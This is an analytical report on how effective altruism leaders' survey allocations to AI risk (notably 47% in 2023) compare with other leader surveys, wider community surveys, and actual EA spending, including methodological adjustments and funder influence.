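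Robinson describes how such dependence can arise. Most of CEA's funding in 2024 came from the Open Philanthropy team that focused mainly on risks from emerging technologies. Robinson did not think CEA had to share its funder's priorities exactly, but felt it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. CEA also had to make progress on measures its funders cared about to get further grants. Robinson also saw a risk of circularity in the forum itself. People could cite its surveys to justify more emphasis on existential risk, CEA could then invite more people who worked on it, and the next survey would reflect the new guest list.

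The data cannot show how much any of this affected the 47%. CEA asked about organisations' priorities, but most people answered the allocation question with their own views, and a director can follow a funder's priorities at work while privately disagreeing. Because the deference survey was anonymous, nobody can check whether people who reported more deference also gave AI a larger share. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, since Open Philanthropy may have funded people because they already agreed with it, and the same arguments may have persuaded both.

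## How the 2023 figures compare with other surveys and with actual spending

Invitees to the 2023 forum wanted 47% of resources to go to AI risk, a larger share than leaders chose in 2019, 2020 or 2024. This was also about twice the share that members of the wider community chose a few months later, and well above AI's share of EA spending. Some of these gaps reflect real differences in priorities, but others arise because the surveys divided EA's work into different categories.

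### Other surveys of leaders

The August 2017 survey is hard to compare with the 2023 figures because 80,000 Hours asked which fund was most effective, not how to divide resources. Its sample also leaned heavily towards people working for meta organisations or on the far future. One respondent counted 14 people in the first group and 12.5 in the second, compared with 3 working on poverty and 1.5 on animals, plus five who were unaffiliated. 80,000 Hours replied that the main problem was that GiveWell, a large evaluator of global health charities, was underrepresented, with only one vote from its staff.

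In 2019, CEA did ask how to divide resources, and 33 people answered at least part of the survey. On average they gave 54.3% to long-term causes, 23.5% to near-term causes and 20.3% to meta work. AI received roughly 30%, including about 18 percentage points for scenarios where advanced AI arrives soon.

CEA never officially released the 2020 results, but Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, summarised them in its article *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). AI received 28%. Todd noted that staff from longtermist organisations made up a larger share of attendees in 2020 than in 2019.

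Rethink Priorities asked the 25 respondents at the 2024 forum two questions about allocating resources. On the broad question, respondents allocated 45.2% to longtermist causes, 23.8% to near-term work for animals and 22.6% to near-term work for humans. On the detailed question, which covered only financial resources, they allocated 26.8% to AI, 15.7% to global health and 14.7% to farm animal welfare.

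These AI figures are not directly comparable with the 47% from 2023, when recruiting AI safety researchers counted towards AI. In 2019, and in the detailed 2024 question, community-building had its own category, so respondents could have counted that recruiting there instead. The 2023 method therefore gives AI a larger share even if priorities are the same.

One way to adjust for this is to remove meta work and other unclassified work, then compare only long-term and near-term causes:

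Adjusted long-term share = long-term / (long-term + near-term)

This gives 54.3 / (54.3 + 23.5), or 70%, for 2019 and 74% for 2023. For 2024, using the broad question, it gives 45.2 / (45.2 + 23.8 + 22.6), or 49%. A similar calculation for AI removes only meta work from the total.

| Forum | Long-term causes, adjusted | AI, as reported | AI, without meta work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 70% | about 30% | about 38% |
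| 2020 | about 68% | 28% | about 36% |
| 2023 | 74% | 47% | 47% |
| 2024 | 49% | 27% | about 32% |

The adjustment removes roughly half the gap between 2019 and 2023. It assumes meta work serves each cause in proportion to that cause's share of non-meta work, which may be wrong. If leaders in 2019 had wanted all meta work to serve AI, AI's share would have been about 50%, slightly above the 2023 figure. The same extreme assumption gives only about 42% in 2024, so how meta work is counted cannot explain the whole drop from 2023 to 2024.

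The 2023 figure for long-term causes is also a little too high for this comparison, because it includes cause-prioritisation research, which counted as meta work in 2019. Excluding the whole category that includes this research lowers the figure from 74% to 72%.

### The drop in 2024

The adjusted share for long-term causes fell by about 25 points between 2023 and 2024, and part of the drop may come from differences in the options listed. Four of the six areas in 2023 concerned the long-term future, but only one of the three areas named in the broad 2024 question did. People who divide a total among listed options often lean towards equal shares. Equal shares would have given long-term causes 67% in 2023 and 33% in 2024.

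The detailed 2024 question gives a fairer comparison with 2019 because many of its categories match. Rethink Priorities found that AI's share was similar in the two years, while global health rose from 10.9% to 16.2% and farm animal welfare from 9.5% to 15.2%. Cause-prioritisation research fell from 9.4% to 5.5%. So leaders in 2024 favoured near-term causes more than leaders in 2019 did, but they took the extra resources mostly from areas other than AI.

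The change of guests may also have contributed. In the replies to *Meta Coordination Forum 2024*, an organiser confirmed that CEA had selected people who worked on EA's brand and funding. These people might favour a broader mix of causes than specialists in existential risk would.

Answers for longtermist causes in 2024 ranged from about 25% to 80%. By a rough calculation, even if every newcomer gave the lowest answer and the returning guests matched the 2023 average, newcomers would have had to make up more than half of the respondents to bring the average down to 45%. New guests are therefore unlikely to explain the drop unless the returning guests were also less longtermist than the 2023 group as a whole. That can't be ruled out, because nobody has published the answers of people who took both surveys.

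The clearest evidence of a change in attitudes comes from the statement that "we" should promote AI safety ideas more than other EA ideas. Invitees in 2023 leaned slightly towards agreement, while respondents in 2024 leaned slightly towards disagreement, a fall of more than one point on the seven-point scale. Rethink Priorities calculated a p-value of 0.002, which means that if the two groups had the same underlying views, a difference at least this large would occur about twice in a thousand comparisons. The difference remains statistically significant after a correction for testing six statements, which raises the p-value to about 0.012.

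But the new guests could also explain the fall, since people chosen for their work on EA's brand have reason to resist promoting one cause above the rest. With only 25 respondents in 2024, the survey could also have missed smaller changes on the other statements.

### The wider community

The EA Survey is an online questionnaire open to anyone involved in the movement. Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey* (2024) that about 600 people took a supplementary survey between December 2023 and January 2024, although not all answered every question. Its question on resources used largely the same wording as CEA's question for the forum.

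On average, these respondents gave global health and development 29.7%, AI risk 23.2%, farm animal welfare 18.7%, other existential risks 16.0%, wild animal welfare 5.1% and other causes 7.3%. They gave AI half the share that forum invitees did, and gave global health and animals each about twice the share that invitees did. The two groups gave similar shares to existential risks other than AI, with 16% from the community and 19% from invitees.

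Todd (2020) argued in *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* that gaps of this kind do not show leaders to be out of step with the movement's core. He noted that the EA Survey includes many people with only a loose connection to EA, so he looked at how engaged respondents said they were on a scale from 1 to 5. In 2019, about 450 of 2,100 respondents chose 5, which the survey defined as heavy involvement, such as helping to lead a group or working for an EA organisation.

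Among those 450, 48% named a longtermist cause as their top priority, 28% a meta cause and 24% a near-term cause. Leaders that year had given these areas 54%, 20% and 24% of resources. When Todd included people who chose 4, the longtermist share fell to 43% and the near-term share rose to 33%. People who chose 3 differed much more, and their most popular causes were global poverty and climate change. Todd concluded that leaders reflected the priorities of the most engaged 1,000 to 2,000 people fairly well, and that the main divide was between this core and newer or less involved members.

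A weakness of the comparison, which Todd acknowledged, is that leaders divided up resources while survey respondents named one top cause. These measures can give very different results, so close agreement between them could be a coincidence. For example, if everyone in a group wanted 40% for AI, 30% for global health and 30% for animals, all of them would name AI as their top cause, but their average share for AI would be 40%.

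Readers also questioned what engagement measures. Several suggested that people who were unpersuaded by longtermism might have drifted away or come to see themselves as less involved, leaving a core that agreed with the leaders. Todd replied that leaders would still represent the current core, and that the problem to solve was people leaving. Others thought many members had simply changed their minds. Rethink Priorities found in the 2019 EA Survey that 42% of respondents had changed their cause focus since joining, and 54% of those had moved towards the long-term future or catastrophic risks. Those who moved this way were nearly a quarter of all respondents, so persuasion clearly contributed. But a survey of current members misses most of those who have left, so it cannot show how much departures contributed.

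The supplement allows a better test because its respondents divided resources the same way the leaders did. Elsey and Moss counted people who chose 4 or 5 as highly engaged. Highly engaged respondents gave somewhat more to AI and farm animals, and less to global health, than less engaged respondents did, but both groups ranked the causes in the same order, with global health first and AI second.

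Elsey and Moss do not state the AI share for highly engaged respondents in their text, but other figures put an upper limit on it. About 55% of respondents to the main 2022 survey were highly engaged. If the proportion was the same in the supplement, the highly engaged could have averaged at most 42% for AI, and only if everyone else had given it nothing. The true figure must have been much lower, since the differences between the groups were modest. The 47% therefore did not represent the views of the movement's engaged half, though it might have been closer to those of the smaller group who chose 5.

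In the main 2022 survey, AI risk had the highest average rating of any cause among highly engaged respondents. About 47% gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, compared with 13% who gave it only to near-term ones. Todd's method gives a different impression because many engaged members evidently regarded AI as a top priority but still wanted most resources to go elsewhere.

The gap between leaders and engaged members looks smaller in later data. In the 2024 EA Survey, which about 1,850 people answered, AI risk tied with global health as the highest-rated cause. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) notes that global health and poverty had dominated the early surveys. Respondents in 2024 gave longtermist causes about 35% of resources on average. Highly engaged respondents gave them 39%, only six points below the leaders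 at the 2024 forum, and less engaged respondents gave them 30%.

Todd's claim therefore fits the 2024 forum better than the 2023 one. The community's figures also changed far less than the leaders' did, which makes it less likely that a general retreat from longtermism caused the leaders' 25-point drop. In the supplement, AI and other existential risks together received 39%, and a year later longtermist causes received 35%.

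### Where money and people go

Spending records reflect actual decisions, but compiling them requires deciding what counts as EA money. For his 2019 estimates in 80,000 Hours, Todd averaged three years of Open Philanthropy grants, added donations that GiveWell had influenced and guessed at the rest. He left out the Gates Foundation and other donors who did not give explicitly as part of EA. The total came to $416 million, of which global health received 44%, farm animal welfare 13%, biosecurity 10% and AI 10%. He concluded that it did not seem fair to say AI dominated EA.

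AI made up 18% of the work reported by the most engaged respondents to the 2019 EA Survey, more than any other category, while global poverty made up 6%. Someone who mostly met other committed members could therefore think AI was the dominant cause, even though it received a small part of the money.

Todd combined money and labor by valuing each year of work at $100,000, a figure he said could be wrong by a factor of ten. This put AI at 13% of all resources and global health at 30%. One reader, replying to the EA Forum copy of 80,000 Hours' estimates, thought $400,000 was more realistic. At that value, global health's share drops to about 18%, but AI's rises only to about 16%. At either value, AI received far less than the 28% that leaders wanted in 2020.

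The most complete later estimate of funding, Tyler Maule's from November 2023, put 70.4% in global health, 16.2% in longtermist causes, 7.9% in meta work and 5.5% in animal welfare, according to Simnegar's *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)*. Even if all the meta funding had served longtermist causes, they would have received 24%, about a third of what forum invitees wanted that year, and AI's share must have been smaller. The 30% share for AI that Justen and colleagues had asked AI safety experts to assume was therefore probably too high, if that share is measured mainly by money.

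Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest EA funder, spent a larger share on AI than EA donors as a whole. A reader of Rethink Priorities' 2024 results estimated that 46.6% of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant money went to global health, 17.8% to its main programme on AI risk and 16.0% to farm animals. Its total AI share was higher, because some of its other programmes also covered AI. The best comparison is with leaders at the 2024 forum, who wanted 26.8% of financial resources to go to AI. Open Philanthropy's share was therefore at most nine percentage points below what leaders wanted.

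### Why spending differs from the ideal

Actual spending differs from what leaders want mainly because nobody controls all of the money. GiveWell attracts many donors who want to help people in poverty and would not give to AI safety instead. A leader who wants AI to have 47% of EA's resources cannot redirect those donations, and moving more of Open Philanthropy's budget to AI would only partly offset them.

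Causes also differ in how much money they can use. Todd thought global health already had proven programmes ready to expand, while other fields were still building capacity and working out what to support. Large health charities can also hire people with no connection to EA, as one reader pointed out, whereas fewer people outside EA shared its view of what mattered in AI safety. This helps explain why global health received a much larger share of EA's money than of its members' time.

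Survey respondents can ignore such limits. In 2019, leaders gave wild animal welfare an average of 3.5%, which one reader calculated would mean 35 of the 1,000 most engaged people working on it. The most significant EA organisation in that field then had eight staff, mostly part-time. A five-year ideal for AI may likewise depend on researchers and managers the field does not yet have.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of donors' priorities. Simnegar argues that donors should consider everyone's giving together and fund the cause furthest below its share in their ideal allocation, even if they value another cause more. Simnegar would give longtermist causes the largest share of EA's resources but donates to animal welfare because it seems more underfunded. One reader objected that this approach rewards people who act strategically. Suppose half of 100 fund managers want only stocks and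 half want an even split between stocks and bonds. If each invests according to their own view, 25% of the money goes into bonds. If those who want an even split buy only bonds, the total reaches the 50% they wanted.

In 2023, Forum invitees suggested digital minds, invertebrates and wild animals as possible neglected causes. Simnegar lists all three among the areas that Open Philanthropy was leaving. According to a reader, it was leaving them because Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of its grants, wanted to be selective about which controversies it took on, not because Open Philanthropy thought these areas deserved less money.

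EA organisations have taken different approaches to AI since the survey. CEA decided in 2024 to keep promoting EA's principles rather than a single cause, while 80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would focus more on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. In 2020, according to Todd, 80,000 Hours had planned to spend about 20% of its effort on problems outside its main priorities, such as global health and factory farming.
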